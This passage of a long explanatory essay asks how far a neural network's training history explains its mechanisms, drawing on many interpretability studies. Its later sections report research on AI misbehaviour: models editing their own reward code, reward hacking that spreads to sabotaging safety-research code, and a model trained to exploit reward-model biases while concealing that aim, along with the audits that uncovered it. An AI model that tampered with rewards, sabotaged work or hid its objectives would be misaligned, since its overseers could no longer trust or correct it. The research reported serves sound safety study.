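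A later paper with some of the same authors, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), questions whether networks use the clock at all. The team re-examined a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published and found, in its first layer after attention, the same flat disc of halfway points as in a pizza network. Across 703 trained networks, those with constant and variable attention were almost indistinguishable on the team's measures. They concluded that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". Networks that received the two numbers side by side, without first adding or mixing them, did differ, because their first layer had the shape of a doughnut's surface, which gives the disc when flattened in a certain way.

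If this is right, the clock was what Craver would call a how-possibly model, even though Nanda and colleagues had tested it by removing parts of their network. The pizza is also incomplete. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues listed the outputs of one part of the network for every input, which confirmed that this part doubles the angle but doesn't explain how.

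The dispute is partly about the level at which to describe a mechanism. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, note that an explanation may hold across networks at a higher level while the components underneath change. Williams and colleagues add that there is no single correct level at which to divide up a network, since the best level depends on what a researcher wants to know. The abstract algorithm may be enough to explain why a network can add. But it leaves open whether the network's scores fall when the numbers are far apart on a circle, and a researcher needs to know this to predict which sums the network is least confident on.

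McCracken and colleagues may therefore have found something that can be predicted from the task. But nobody knew from the task alone that networks would use circles. Researchers learned that by examining the networks' internals, and only then could they guess from a description of the training what the next network would contain.

### Training runs that generalise differently

Networks can also learn from the same data and then behave differently on new inputs. In an early demonstration, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) further trained Google's language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They did 100 separate runs, all with the same examples and the same initial BERT weights. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer differed.

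The runs had similar accuracy on new sentences like those in training, between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence uses the same words as the first but doesn't follow from it. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Guessing would have given 50%, so even the best run did not reliably distinguish subject from object. The worst run got every pair wrong, as it would if it had learned to treat one sentence as following from another whenever the other contains all its words.

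Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for the source of this spread by blending the weights of pairs of these networks. If a weight is 0.2 in one network and 0.6 in the other, an equal blend sets it to 0.4. Blends of two networks that generalised in the same way usually worked well, but blends of networks that generalised differently made more errors on ordinary sentences than either original network. The blending results separated the networks into two groups, one that mostly ignored word order and one that was sensitive to sentence structure.

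Juneja and colleagues followed networks during training on a similar task, judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Some networks near the boundary drifted into the other valley, but those well inside a valley moved deeper into it. Further training on the same data would not have brought all the runs together. The outcome was path dependent, like the evolution of citrate use in Lenski's flasks, although here the accidents were only the shuffled order of the data and a few random numbers.

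Differences between random starts affect some parts of a network more than others. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023) compared 25 BERTs that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a computer's pseudorandom choices. The study aligned the networks as closely as possible, then measured how much their activity still differed. Activity was similar in the first six layers, with a distance of about 0.02, but the distance rose to over 0.06 in the later layers. These distances don't show whether the networks use different mechanisms.

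A more controlled experiment shows how much a fuller description of training can help. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fit all the training data equally well. One accepts any string with as many opening as closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to nest properly. For example, both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()))".

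All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same sort. Li and colleagues then tried strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but don't nest. Most networks fairly consistently followed either the equal-numbers rule or the nesting rule. A smaller group accepted any string that began with an opening bracket, a shortcut they didn't use on ordinary strings. Li and colleagues suspect this shortcut was left over from an early stage of training.

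Some of this variation came from the engineer's design choices. Networks with one layer never learned the nesting rule, while those with two or three layers might learn either rule. A penalty on large weights also affected which rule a network learned. Li and colleagues trained 15 networks for each combination of settings, using five sets of starting weights and three orders of data, and found that the random seed still had an influence. So it was hard to predict from the dataset alone how a network would treat "))((", and knowing its depth and settings as well narrowed the possibilities but did not always leave just one.

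Inside some networks, attention heads (the units that carry out attention) detected where the nesting had already failed. Networks whose heads did this on ordinary strings usually went on to apply the nesting rule to the unfamiliar ones. But when Li and colleagues disabled the heads, they found that some had been working against that rule. A feature inside a network can therefore be a reliable sign of what the network will do without being part of the mechanism that produces that behavior.

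### From predicting words to planning them

People often argue that a language model can't plan or understand because its training only adjusted it to predict the next word. The argument needs another premise:

1. Training adjusted the model only to predict the next word.
2. Training can't give a model an ability that its objective doesn't mention.
3. So the model can't plan or understand.

The second premise is false. The objective in modular addition scored only whether answers were right, yet training produced networks that arrange numbers around circles. A more careful critic might say that training can't produce an ability that doesn't help meet the objective. That is more plausible, though such an ability could arise as a by-product. But the critic would then have to show that planning doesn't help to predict words.

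A model trained to predict the next word can sometimes do better by looking further ahead. Suppose a text says that a woman who audits companies is "an accountant". A model can better predict "an" rather than "a" if it has computed which word is likely to follow. The people who wrote the training text often planned ahead, so working out how a sentence will continue can also improve a model's predictions.

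The usual method of training also rewards such preparation directly. A model predicts every word in a passage, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the total error:

total error = error on word 1 + error on word 2 + … + error on the last word

A transformer can use what it computes at one word when it predicts later words. If a computation at the end of one line of a poem doesn't help predict the next word but does help predict a rhyme seven words later, it still reduces the total prediction error, so gradient descent can strengthen it.

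During training, a language model's errors on later words can change the computation it does at earlier ones. Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine tested how much this matters in "Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" (2024) by training some models with that influence blocked. Blocking it made a clear difference on an artificial task designed to require preparation. On ordinary text, small language models did nearly as well with it blocked, which suggests that the computation that helped with the next word mostly helped with later words anyway. Preparation seemed to matter more in larger models. The training objective can therefore reward planning, but finding out whether a particular model plans still requires examining that model.

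"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025), by Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, examines how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line, and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had built a more readable substitute for parts of the model and used it to break the model's activity into patterns linked to particular words or ideas. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, they found patterns linked to "rabbit" and "habit".

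Such patterns might have had no effect on what the model wrote, so the researchers changed them in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they put in "green" instead, it wrote about freeing the carrot "from the garden's green". The words before the ending changed too, as we would expect if the model was writing towards a word it had already chosen. In a sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word about 70% of the time.

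This is strong evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can aim for a rhyme in advance, but it doesn't show how often models do so. Anthropic had also trained it on more than predicting text, so the result alone doesn't prove that prediction is enough to produce planning.

Later studies looked at more models. In "What's the Plan?" (2026), Jim Maar, Denis Paperno and colleagues used a simpler method to change the rhyme at the end of the first line. This changed the words leading up to the new rhyme in many models, including some with only about a billion weights. Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen were more cautious in "Latent Planning Emerges with Scale" (2026). They studied Qwen-3 models of different sizes and counted a model as planning only if it represented a future word in a way that both led to that word and shaped the words before it. Larger models did this more, for example by choosing "an"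 because "accountant" was coming. In couplets, the models often settled on a rhyme early but seldom prepared for it far ahead.

These results are compatible. If researchers insert a rhyme and the model writes towards it, the model has a mechanism for using a target, but it may not usually set one itself. The results also don't settle whether a model understands rabbits, because choosing a word in advance is a much narrower ability than understanding. The critic may be right about understanding, but nobody can prove it from the training objective. A defender who argues that a model must plan because planning helps with prediction makes a similar mistake, since the objective rewards many abilities that a particular network never acquires.

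### From reward to goal

A similar argument leads people to say that a system must want whatever its training rewarded, or even that it must want reward. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a number, the reward, that says how well it did. Alex Turner argued in "Reward Is Not the Optimization Target" (2022) that reward isn't, in general, what the trained system pursues. A simple form of one common training rule shows why:

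change in weights = step size × reward × the direction that makes the action more likely

Reward controls how much the training rule changes the network. The rule does not require the network to receive the reward as an input or to represent it. It strengthens whatever inside the network led to the rewarded action. If two different internal processes would both have produced that action, the reward does not distinguish between them.

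In "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers later moved it, the character usually still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end. The reward was for getting the coin, but running to the end had earned just as much during training, so two rules fit everything the network had met, as with Li's brackets. Putting the coin somewhere else in even 2% of the training levels made the failure much less common.

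This network's behaviour in CoinRun doesn't rule out the possibility that it has no goal at all, only a habit of moving right. Turner and several colleagues examined a different network from the same project in "Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" (2023). A simulated mouse had learned to find cheese that was always near the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found eleven groups of units that tracked the cheese's position, and by altering them they could sometimes send the mouse to a place they chose. This is better evidence of something like a goal than behaviour alone, though the corner still attracted the mouse.

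A stronger objection to Turner is that enough varied training should favour systems that do pursue reward. Whenever the coin is not at the right-hand wall, a network that runs to the wall loses reward, and training will correct it. A network that identified what earned reward in each new situation would never need correcting. Turner replies that training can strengthen only behaviour the system actually produces, so it can't reinforce a way of getting reward that the system never uses. He also didn't claim that no system could come to pursue reward.

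Language models make this possibility more realistic, since their training text discusses rewards and tests and they can sometimes work out how they will be graded. In "Sycophancy to Subterfuge" (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. They then gave the models a chance, which training had not included, to edit the code that calculated their reward. The models did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts, while a model without this training never did in 100,000. This shows that learning to game easier tasks can, in rare cases, lead to tampering with reward.

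A similar reward had different effects depending on the instructions that accompanied it during training. In "Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL" (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave models documents describing ways to cheat, then trained them on programming tasks where cheating could earn full marks. The models learned to cheat and also began to misbehave elsewhere, for example by sabotaging code meant for safety research. When the researchers repeated the training with a line in the instructions saying that cheating was acceptable, the models still cheated nearly all the time, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

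Someone who knew only that both sets of models had earned reward by cheating would expect them to have learned the same thing. A fuller description of their training would include the instructions, which differed. But even with that description, it would have been hard to predict before the experiment how much one sentence would matter.

### A complete training history

A defender of genetic explanation can answer that all these descriptions were incomplete. A complete training history includes the starting weights, every example in order, the settings and any random numbers. Given all of these, each update follows from the one before.

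A complete training history determines a network's weights. An engineer who repeated every step, with the same rounding, would get exactly the same network. At this level of detail, McCoy's 100 runs had 100 different histories, and each history determined its result.

But a complete record still doesn't show which events in it mattered. Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers who trace a behaviour to particular training examples may be asking either how an example affected this network, given everything else that happened in this run, or how it tends to affect networks when they shuffle the data and train again. The answers can differ because examples that come later in training have more influence. The log is consistent with both, so researchers have to decide which question their explanation should address.

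Repeating the steps also doesn't explain how the resulting network works. Suppose a network has two weights, *u* and *v*, and multiplies its input by *u* and then by *v*. It is trained to make its output equal its input, so any weights with *u* × *v* = 1 will do. If the steps are small, gradient descent takes both weights towards 1 when they start at 0.5, and towards −1 when they start at −0.5. So the starting weights explain why one network ended up with negative weights and the other didn't.

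The network with negative weights gives the right answer, though, because its first weight reverses the sign of the input and its second reverses it back. Someone can see this from the weights without knowing where training began, and it would be just as true if both weights had started at −0.4. An engineer who repeated the training would only get the weights already in the file, −1 and −1, and might not notice that the two reversals cancel out.

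## What the training record adds to the study of a finished network

An engineer who looked only at the finished weights, −1 and −1, could also change the first weight to 1, see every answer come out with the wrong sign, and wrongly conclude that a network has to reverse its input to do this task. This network does need its first reversal, but the one that started with both weights at 0.5 learned the task without any. Her test shows what one finished network depends on, but to learn whether a network had to develop that feature, she would need other training runs or earlier stages of the same one.

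### Interpretability creationism

Saphra called the habit of studying only finished networks "interpretability creationism" in a 2023 post of that name. She recalls that Europeans once admired small birds for their hospitality in raising cuckoo chicks, but anyone who knows how cuckoos evolved can see that the birds are victims of a parasite. She thinks researchers tell similarly pleasing stories about networks. A structure they find might be in use, but it might also be vestigial, like the human tailbone, if it was only used earlier in training. Or it might be a side effect of training that was never useful.

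Switching a structure off doesn't always show whether it does anything useful. In a later post, *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra argues that a vestigial part can become so entangled with working parts that removing it does damage. She similarly told Quanta Magazine that a neuron whose removal ruins a model's French may matter only because it interacts strongly with the rest of the model. Nor does a harmless removal show that a structure was never needed, since a network may work without a structure it needed in order to learn, just as a stone arch stands without the wooden frame that held it up during building.

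Her remedy is to repeat any analysis of a finished network on several checkpoints. Juneja's team, which included Saphra, needed checkpoints to rule out the possibility that one of its two groups of BERT networks was just slower to learn. Even the random starting weights are useful, because an interpretation that looks just as good before training is no evidence of what the network learned. Biderman and colleagues point out that two popular methods can produce plausible interpretations of untrained networks. These methods are sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into simpler patterns, and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that affect the output.

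Saphra concedes that some claims need no training record, such as the claim that a certain neuron responds to a certain property of the input. Saphra also concedes that causal claims need interventions, because watching one thing appear after another doesn't show that the first produced the second. The remaining claim is that checkpoints provide evidence that can help researchers decide whether and when a structure matters.

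In a 2026 position paper, Biderman, Saphra and others distinguish asking why a model gave a particular output from asking why it developed that behaviour. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men in response to "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to people's requests. This changed the pictures without anyone asking how the model had come to associate chief executives with white men. Biderman and colleagues consider the question about development more scientific, because an explanation of a training process applies to every model the process produces. They would measure progress by whether researchers can predict a property before training ends, change it during training, and eventually design training that reliably produces it. They add that these abilities are not enough for understanding, since someone might predict a property just by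 fitting a curve to past runs.

Their two questions leave out how a network works, which analysis can explain. An account of how a network adds, for example, covers every sum it can do, not just a single result. A better reason for their view is that an analysis of one network may not apply to the next. They cite work by Curt Tigges and colleagues, who found that the general mechanisms for several tasks stayed the same across checkpoints and model sizes, while the neurons involved kept changing.

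### Neurons that respond to one kind of image

Networks that sort photographs into classes such as cats and buses often contain neurons that respond much more strongly to one class than to the others. When researchers switched off such neurons in finished networks, accuracy often fell very little, so a network may not rely on its cat neurons to recognise cats.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, pointed out that this test can mislead. Several neurons may do the same job, so that losing one makes little difference. The test also can't show whether a network needs to learn such neurons in the first place. They therefore changed the training. They gave each neuron a score:

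selectivity = (response to favourite class − response to other classes) / (response to favourite class + response to other classes)

A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. Leavitt and Morcos added the network's average score to the training objective as a penalty, so gradient descent lowered that average along with the errors.

In ResNet18, a mild penalty on selectivity cut its average from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. A stronger penalty cut selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as with no penalty, and still stronger penalties lowered it. A second network, trained on different images, performed just as well with its selectivity cut by a factor of 2.5. Rewarding selectivity instead lowered accuracy. A further check showed that the networks had not simply moved the same selectivity into combinations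 of neurons.

This left the question of why networks develop these neurons if they can do without them. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, measured selectivity in a larger network, ResNet-50, after each epoch (one pass through all the training images). In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch and fell sharply over the next few. The team then applied a strong penalty on selectivity, starting at different points in training. A penalty applied from the beginning reduced accuracy for as long as it lasted, but one introduced after the first epoch or later made almost no difference. When the team removed the early penalty after a few epochs, the network took 20 or more further epochs to recover.

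Ranadive and colleagues concluded that the class-selective neurons in the earlier layers of a finished network are a vestige of early training. They suspect that the network's layers behave so similarly at first that later layers can use crude class detectors in earlier ones as a shortcut. They found that the layers' activity was more alike in the first few epochs, but they don't know why the network needs these neurons then.

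Tests on finished networks had already suggested that these neurons were largely dispensable. The training record indicated that they had mattered earlier in training, and the timed penalties confirmed this. But the curves are averages over many neurons, so they don't show that the neurons selective at the end are the same ones that were selective in the first epoch. The results also come from one network design and one image dataset, apart from a check on two smaller versions of the same design.

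Saphra told Quanta Magazine that preventing these selective neurons from developing improves a network's performance. The mild penalty did improve ResNet18, but Ranadive and colleagues found that a strong penalty from the start harms performance. Selective neurons also stayed important throughout training in the last layers of ResNet-50, as we would expect in layers used to identify the class.

### Attention that follows grammar

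BERT is a masked language model, trained to fill in hidden words. Given "The gardener ___ the roses", some of BERT's attention heads attend from the gap mainly to the verb's subject, "gardener", and others mainly to its object, "roses". Nobody designed the heads to do this. Researchers can score the pattern by counting how often a network's strongest attention links match the grammatical links between words.

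Two studies in 2019 suggested that the pattern matters. One found it in BERT, and the other found that removing specialised heads from translation networks did more damage than removing other heads. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea in several more ways. Saphra, a co-author, compares these tests in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*.

Among 25 finished BERTs trained from different random seeds, those whose attention followed grammar more closely were not significantly better at predicting hidden words or at a test of grammar. This seems to suggest that this attention pattern is a side effect, but the networks may have differed too little for any benefit to show.

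The team then trained BERT again from three random seeds and tracked its development. About 20,000 steps into training, the attention score rose abruptly as the prediction error dropped. As soon as the attention score levelled off, scores on the grammar test jumped. The jumps also appeared when the team used continuous measures, so they weren't produced by pass-or-fail scoring.

To test whether the attention led to the grammar, the team changed the training objective. Discouraging attention to grammatically related words prevented the rise and left the network poor at grammar. Encouraging it made both the attention pattern and the improvement in grammar appear earlier. The first result is ambiguous, because a head that can't attend from a verb to its subject loses information about meaning as well as grammar. The second is less ambiguous, and together they are good evidence that BERT acquires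 some of its grammatical ability through this attention.

More of the attention pattern isn't necessarily better. Encouraging or discouraging the pattern for a sustained period didn't improve the network in the long run, but discouraging it briefly at the start of training did. Because these experiments changed how the networks formed, they don't show how much a finished BERT still relies on the pattern. Testing that would require interfering with its attention heads after training.

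### Induction heads

With induction heads, the training record suggested an explanation that tests on finished models later corrected.

Language models can pick up a pattern from the text in front of them without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. An induction head does this in a simple way. If "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier in a text, the head makes "Dursley" a more likely continuation the next time "Mrs" appears. The mechanism requires two attention heads in different layers. The first copies information about each word to the word after it, which lets the second find the word that followed the earlier "Mrs" and copy it.

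Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers during training. They measured in-context learning by how much smaller a model's prediction error was at the 500th token (a word or piece of a word) of a text than at the 50th. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, in their units of error, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same period. On the opening of a *Harry Potter* book, the models became better at predicting the repeated name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had come before "Dursley".

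The two changes might have had a common cause, such as a new ability to combine the work of different layers. Transformers with only one layer never form induction heads, because the mechanism needs two. So Olsson and colleagues altered the design. A head decides where to look by comparing the current word with a list of numbers, called a key, at each earlier position. They let each position mix in the key from the one before it:

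new key = *s* × own key + (1 − *s*) × previous key

Here *s* is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and models with more layers acquired it earlier than before. In small models made only of attention layers, switching off the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mostly that induction heads formed at about the same time as in-context learning improved. Olsson and colleagues warned that their case was stronger for that point in training than for the end of training.

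Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, showed that this warning was justified. They tested 12 finished models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They defined in-context learning as answering a new case of a task after seeing ten examples, such as words paired with their opposites. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task. Adding this output to a model's activity can make it do the task even without useful examples.

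When Yin and Steinhardt removed the function-vector heads, accuracy fell greatly. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads reduced accuracy no more than removing random heads, as long as the strongest function-vector heads were left in place. On Olsson's measure, induction heads generally mattered more than function-vector heads, though the gap narrowed in larger models. The two teams had used the same name for two different abilities, and the abrupt change during training was evidence about only one of them.

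Checkpoints then helped to explain why removing induction heads had also damaged the other ability in earlier studies. In seven models from the Pythia family, induction heads appeared about 1,000 steps into a run of 143,000, and function-vector heads appeared about 16,000 steps in. Many function-vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, and no heads changed in the other direction. Some heads still performed both functions at the end of training, so removing the top induction heads also removed some function-vector heads.

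Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads are a stepping stone to the more capable function-vector heads. They also consider that these heads may never stop copying patterns and only score lower for it as they take on other work. The stepping-stone idea doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never behaved like induction heads. Researchers could test the idea by preventing induction heads from forming and checking whether function-vector heads still appear, which Yin and Steinhardt leave to future work. Until then, we know the order in which the heads appeared but not whether the later ones needed the earlier ones.

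Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, intervened in the formation of induction heads themselves. They held parts of a network's activity fixed throughout training and identified three smaller mechanisms that interact to produce the sudden change. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found a fairly simple structure in the weights of an induction head and used a simplified transformer to explain where it comes from. They proved that training could change the simplified transformer's weights only within 19 dimensions, and found that three of these account for the head's appearance. They also found that the time the head takes to appear grows with the square of the text's length, so it takes about four times as long when the text is twice as long. This is the kind of prediction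 Biderman and colleagues ask for, but so far it covers only a simplified case.

### Stages and the local learning coefficient

Developmental interpretability, the study of how a network's internal structure forms during training, tries to turn such cases into a general method. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, compares the study of a finished network to anatomy and this approach to embryology. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list developmental interpretability among six approaches to interpretability. Many supporters hope to divide training into stages, with the network building something new in each, so that they can study a handful of changes instead of millions of updates.

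A network's internal organisation may change while its error hardly does, so the error curve doesn't always show where a stage begins. Researchers therefore also track the local learning coefficient, which comes from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory. Roughly, it measures how tightly the training data constrain the weights near a given point.

The network with two weights, *u* and *v*, shows what this means. Its perfect weights lie along the curve *u* × *v* = 1. Weights that fit almost perfectly, with an error of at most ε, form a thin strip around it. If we reduce ε to a quarter of its value, the strip becomes half as wide, so its area halves. In another network, only one pair of weights might be perfect, with the error rising around it like the sides of a bowl. The good weights would then form a disc, and reducing ε to a quarter would also reduce the disc's area to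 a quarter. Leaving out a factor that changes slowly, the general rule is

volume of good weights near a point ≈ constant × ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, which is 1/2 for the strip and 1 for the disc. A lower value means the weights can change in more ways without raising the loss much, and in that sense the network is simpler.

Nobody can measure such a volume directly when there are millions of weights. Instead, researchers shift the weights of a checkpoint many times by small random amounts, favouring shifts that keep the error low, and calculate

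λ ≈ (*n* / log *n*) × (average error nearby − error at the checkpoint)

where *n* is the number of training examples and log is the natural logarithm. With a million examples, an average rise in error of 0.001 gives a λ of about 72.

In "Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers" (2025), Jesse Hoogland, George Wang and colleagues tracked λ in a small two-layer language model and divided training into stages at the points where λ levelled off. The model first learned common word pairs, then longer common phrases. It next developed heads that attend to the previous word, and finally induction heads. Members of the same group later applied related measures to individual parts of such a model and, in "Embryology of a Language Model" (2025), reported a structure that counts spaces, which nobody had been looking for.

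Some structures exist only for part of training. In "Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers" (2025), Liam Carroll and colleagues trained small transformers to work out a hidden rule from pairs of numbers. With a moderate variety of rules in the training data, the transformers first used a general method and later specialised in the rules they had been trained on. The group thinks this happened because the general method is simpler but less accurate on the training data, and accuracy counts for more as training goes on. Their measurements of λ supported this explanation. Someone who examined only the finished transformers might never learn that they had once used the general method.

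But λ doesn't show which mechanism a network has formed. In the network with two weights, λ is 1/2 at (1, 1), where neither weight reverses the input, and also at (−1, −1), where both do. The error is the same at both points too. Hoogland and colleagues used λ to decide when to look, but they knew that a stage had produced induction heads because they examined the heads. A flat stretch in λ also doesn't prove that nothing is happening, since two changes could cancel out. And the theory behind λ describes weights at a minimum of the error, which a checkpoint from the middle of training usually hasn't reached, so researchers have to check each time whether the stages found with λ correspond to anything inside the network.

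The number of stages also depends on what researchers measure. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kangaslahti and others in which overall error fell smoothly while the model made sudden gains in particular skills. The gains became visible only when the researchers separated the error by type of example.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about a theory of training because researchers can record every weight and update. They say the obstacle is complexity, since nothing in the process is hidden. They expect the theory to predict broad statistics of a network, as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, and to leave particular mechanisms largely to interpretability research.

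### Predicting behaviour from the objective

The best argument for predicting a model's behaviour from its training objective doesn't require checkpoints. In "Embers of Autoregression" (2023), Thomas McCoy, who had led the study of 100 BERT runs, and colleagues including Shunyu Yao argued that we should start from the problem a system was trained to solve. They reasoned that a model trained mainly to predict the next word should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood has no bearing on correctness.

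One such task is decoding a simple cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "png". Anyone who knows the rule can decode a strange sentence as reliably as an ordinary one. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. It was also better at this cipher, which people often use online to hide spoilers, than at ciphers that move letters by less common distances.

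Probability theory explains why a good predictor might make such mistakes:

P(sentence | code) ∝ P(code | sentence) × P(sentence)

If a model decoded perfectly, the first term on the right would be zero for every sentence except the correct one, so it wouldn't matter how common each sentence was. But suppose the model decodes imperfectly, and the code seems to fit the correct sentence 20 times better than a similar wrong one. If the wrong sentence is 100 times more common, the model will favour the wrong one by 5 to 1.

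This was a risky prediction, since few people would expect a computer's success at a mechanical task to depend on whether the answer sounds natural. McCoy and colleagues found similar effects across eleven tasks. They predict which problems a model will fail on more often, which anyone can check, rather than which abilities it lacks, as people do when they argue that a model can't plan because its training only rewarded prediction.

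McCoy and colleagues tested the argument further in 2024 by repeating their experiments on o1, a reasoning model OpenAI released that year. OpenAI had trained o1 to write out a long chain of steps before answering, using reinforcement learning to reward chains that led to good answers. It did far better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But on the cipher it still got 92% of the most likely sentences right and only 47% of the least likely. It also tended to write more steps when the answer was unlikely. Models have improved a great deal since o1, so these figures are weak evidence of how well current ones decode.

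McCoy and colleagues say that o1 behaves as expected for a model trained both to predict text and to reason. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because training in prediction can explain why a new model is sensitive to likelihood and training in reasoning can explain why it isn't. To make a risky prediction again, someone would have to say in advance how much a given amount of training in reasoning should shrink the gap between likely and unlikely answers.

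The training objective also doesn't show how a model decodes a message. The model might work out every letter and then replace an odd word with a more familiar one, or it might recognise a few words and guess the rest. Testing it on coded strings of random letters would help to tell these apart. A model that works letter by letter should still get most of the letters right, because the strings don't resemble familiar words, whereas a model that guesses from a few words would have none to recognise.

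## Training data and internal inspection compared on the same models

The cipher experiments tested a prediction based on a very short description of training, because OpenAI hasn't published the details. Researchers who train a model themselves can make a fuller comparison, because they know what it learned from. They can check how well the data predict what the model became, and whether someone who sees only the finished model can work out how it was trained. When they deliberately train a model to have a known quirk or fault, they call it a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists breed for experiments.

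### The hidden-objective audit

In "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit mistakes in reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. The model first learned from synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study. The study's supposed finding was that all reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. It also acted on the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models as well as 47 separate habits.

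Four teams who didn't know any of this then investigated the model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that three teams had the weights and a sample of the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and didn't find it. The successful methods included searching the training data and using sparse autoencoders to find patterns that became active when the model exploited a preference. Another method was to make the model write the user's next message, which worked because its training in secrecy had covered only its own side of the conversation.

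The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so it is unclear from the game which mattered more. The game also had only four teams, and people can't play twice once they know the answer. Anthropic therefore repeated it with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with similar tools found the objective in 13% of single attempts. The rate rose to 42% when another program ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. Both the interpretability tools and a search of the training data by meaning were key to winning. The developers had also used this game to improve the agents, so these rates may overstate the agents' ability.

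Even the interpretability tools depended on the training data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note that the earlier agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same text as the model, but failed with one that had never processed the invented documents. They worried that the tool might be little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating text. If so, the agents were partly learning about the model's training history when they seemed to be inspecting its present structure.

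The team tried to separate the two with a new tool, which also starts from the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each word. One copy of the model turns these numbers into an English description, and a second copy tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow more accurate recovery. The team trained the tool only on generic text, not on the invented documents.

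Agents with this tool and no training data could find the hidden objective. For example, they would get the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read a description that identified this as a known bias of reward models. A sparse autoencoder trained on generic text revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea that connected them. The new tool's descriptions also include made-up details, and those from a version that read a later layer never mentioned reward models. The team had also changed the grading rules so that an agent could win with evidence from inside the model.

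Agents could also find the fault from the training data alone, but more data made the search harder. Agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training did better than agents that could search every stage. The agents with the full data assumed the fault came from later training and mostly looked there. Those with only the early text searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately.

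### Later audits

An open version of the hidden-objective model shows how much a short description of training can leave out. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on the same invented documents. To make it act on the preferences, they then trained one version to imitate high-scoring answers and another, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), to favour high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones. Only the DPO version went on to exploit the preferences they had left out of this stage.

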